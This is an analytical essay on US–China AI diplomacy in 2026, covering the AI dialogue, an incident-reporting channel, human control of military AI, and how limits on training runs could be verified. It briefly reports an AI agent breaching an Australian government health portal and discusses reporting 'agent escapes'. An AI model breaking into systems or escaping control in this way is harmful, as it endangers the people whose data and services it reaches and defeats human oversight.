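After the May summit in Beijing, China presented a dialogue on AI as a formal result, but the United States initially issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

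US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, set up the AI dialogue in September during negotiations in New York and Washington. They also held its first session then, according to a Chinese government statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's state visit the same week, both governments announced that they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

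*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for AI in general, so the statement isn't specifically about AI that outperforms the best human experts. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

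Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it has senior sponsors who meet often, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could delay it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

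The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement between the two leaders, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks included it. Bessent also described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as major military operations. An AI that chose targets for a single drone would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. In 2024 the two countries had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

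The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, the governments' commitments from 2026 were as follows:

| Meeting | Commitment | Limit on AI | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue on AI, announced by China | None | None |
| Washington, September | Regular talks and an incident channel | None | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, as described by Bessent | On military use only | None announced |

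On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and does not involve China.

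### Warning each other about accidents

The two governments need to agree on what to report before they can use the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would likely trigger a report. Such incidents already cross borders; Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

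Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This threshold would keep the number of reports manageable. It could also exclude agent escapes that do little damage, although these may be the most useful warnings of worse ones.

IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a structure for these exchanges that borrows from the talks the American and Chinese militaries already hold about safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee several smaller groups, with technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two countries would consult again after an incident. Existing military channels would handle AI in weapons and other physical systems.

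An article in War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions, usually without verification or penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent misunderstandings. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent centres for exchanging warnings about nuclear risks, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber crises.

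The article also reports that in spring 2026 a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. A quick call could help in a case like that, because neither government wants a war by mistake. It would do less to stop a government from acting deliberately. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but a warning doesn't show whether the other side has complied.

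Governments can also abandon voluntary measures easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces as called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement. An AI incident channel could fail less openly, since a government that didn't want to reveal a weakness could decide an incident was too minor to report.

### Turning promises into claims that can be checked

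Inspectors can't check a promise to keep AI under human control until somebody defines what would break it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, written by American, Chinese and European researchers, on 24 November. One such claim would be that a company trained no model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP during the year. Another would be that, before releasing a model, the company ran an agreed set of tests to see whether it could help with biological weapons.

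Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Many methods in other proposals seem to fit this division. Inspectors who question a company's staff provide oversight, zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics, and network taps are part of a data centre's infrastructure. Combining the three approaches makes sense because they can fail in different ways. For example, a company might coach its staff to mislead inspectors, but that wouldn't change the traffic a tap records.

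Shih and colleagues say that some of these methods are more mature than others, and they don't present them as ready for a treaty. They say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of governments and companies. They also consider how to develop verification methods that both sides can trust, which matters because neither government is likely to rely on equipment that the other designed alone. The paper shows that Chinese and Western researchers can work on these questions together, but it is weak evidence of what their governments would accept.

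Testing before release may be the easiest subject for the official talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Like the 2029 agreement in the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario, such a rule would cover releases, which are easy to see, but would let a company keep a dangerous model for its own research.

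### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban dispute of 1963 shows why even a precise claim may be hard to check. The War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* explains that seismographs could detect an underground explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have had to visit the site, but Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three.

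The value of an extra visit depends on how well inspectors can choose where to go. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have a 14 per cent chance of finding the test and three would have a 6 per cent chance. If inspectors could use other intelligence to rule out 40 of the tremors, the chances would rise to 70 and 30 per cent, so three well-directed visits would be more likely to find the test than seven random ones.

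The two countries also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the treaty's wording, so agreeing on five visits might not have been enough to keep a ban on underground tests in the treaty. A ban on large AI training runs could face the same problem, because ordinary data centre use could be hard to distinguish from a banned run, as earthquakes were from underground tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but how much protection they provide would depend heavily on chip records and other evidence about which sites to inspect.

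### Why better checks can expose more secrets

Each visit would also have given the other side a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is so rare. A government needs to see enough to know its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later war.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the problem is worse for some weapons. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings, so a government can check many of them from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may have to examine a company's commercial processes to find out which. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, although governments also disagreed about export controls and research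 on defences.

AI data centres share features with both. They are large and use a great deal of electricity, but the same chips can do commercial work, permitted research and military analysis. An inspector checking the size of a training run might need to know how many chips a company has, how they are connected and how busy they are. These details could also reveal how quickly the country could expand its AI programme in a crisis and which sites do national security work.

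The article therefore proposes "filterability", a requirement that the monitoring system separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what the other side has collected, kept and passed on. The network taps and sealed computers proposed for Plan A are attempts to meet this requirement. According to the article, nobody yet knows whether filterability can work for AI data centres against a determined state.

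Even a very short answer can reveal something when inspectors collect it repeatedly. Suppose a company reports each month only whether it has started a large training run, and it answers yes in February, June and October. A rival could infer that the company starts one about every four months, then use satellite images, hiring records and electricity data to estimate when the next model will appear. Better AI would help the rival find such patterns, including in records it collected years earlier. So AI can make an agreement easier to verify, but it can also help rivals learn more from the same inspections.

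### An agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* applies this argument to its imagined US–China agreement on declaring large training runs. A run above an agreed amount of compute would be illegal unless the developer's government had declared it and the other side could monitor it.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large groups of chips to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A technical office run by both countries would receive a limited set of these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If something didn't match, the office could ask for controlled access to the site. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries would have to cooperate too, because a company could train a model on chips abroad.

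If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 H100 chips could finish a run of that size in about twelve days at the speed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes, and a million chips could finish it in little more than a day. If the office checked records once a month, a company with 100,000 chips could start an undeclared run just after one check and finish more than two weeks before the next. The office would therefore need frequent records from the largest sites, even though the rival would learn more about how the company worked from each additional report.

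Four linked companies could also split the run. Each would do a quarter of it, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none would reach the threshold. To detect this, the office would have to know which companies were working together and whether they were exchanging training updates. Searching for hidden chips wouldn't help, because all the chips could be legally declared.

Better algorithms would gradually make the threshold less useful. At the rate of improvement used for the draft treaty, after two years a company could match the original model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without having to declare the run. The governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more runs and more companies. This illustrates the article's main warning that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Opponents of the agreement in either country could also use any remaining doubt to demand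 still more access.

The agreement makes sense only if both governments expect AI development to continue and don't think a small lead will give either one permanent dominance. Each might then give up some secrecy to avoid an expensive emergency response to the other's progress. The article doesn't claim that these conditions hold today. A government that fears superintelligence itself would find advance notice useful mainly as a chance to negotiate a stronger deal.

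### Is confidence-building too slow?

Many experts would start with smaller steps. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two governments share limited information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Researchers outside government could discuss less sensitive subjects. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support (VOA). He added that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

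These steps would be easier to negotiate because neither country would have to give up a technological lead. They could also keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. But the article on confidence-building warns that the negotiations can become an end in themselves, with officials meeting regularly while companies continue to race.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that time is the main thing people need to keep AI under control, and that the US and Chinese governments could have started to create it in September. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also urges both governments to move quickly. Some politicians want much more than talks. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said Congress couldn't wait until 2027.

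Arms control history gives some support to both views. It took 24 years to get from the hotline to an agreement on permanent nuclear risk centres, which is too long for anyone who expects superintelligence around 2030. But the hotline and the partial test ban both date from 1963, so rivals can accept a limit without first spending decades building confidence. The parties could check compliance with the test ban without inspectors, whereas the equipment for comparable checks on frontier AI is still in development.

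The incident channel would be more valuable if governments designed it to support a later agreement. A law requiring companies to report escaped agents could also require them to keep the records needed for declaring training runs. Joint work on tests would give each government technical staff who know their counterparts and can investigate a disputed result. General exchanges of views about risks and benefits would contribute much less to a later agreement. None of these measures would slow AI development directly, so anyone who thinks a dangerous system is only a year or two away has good reason to want limits negotiated at the same time.
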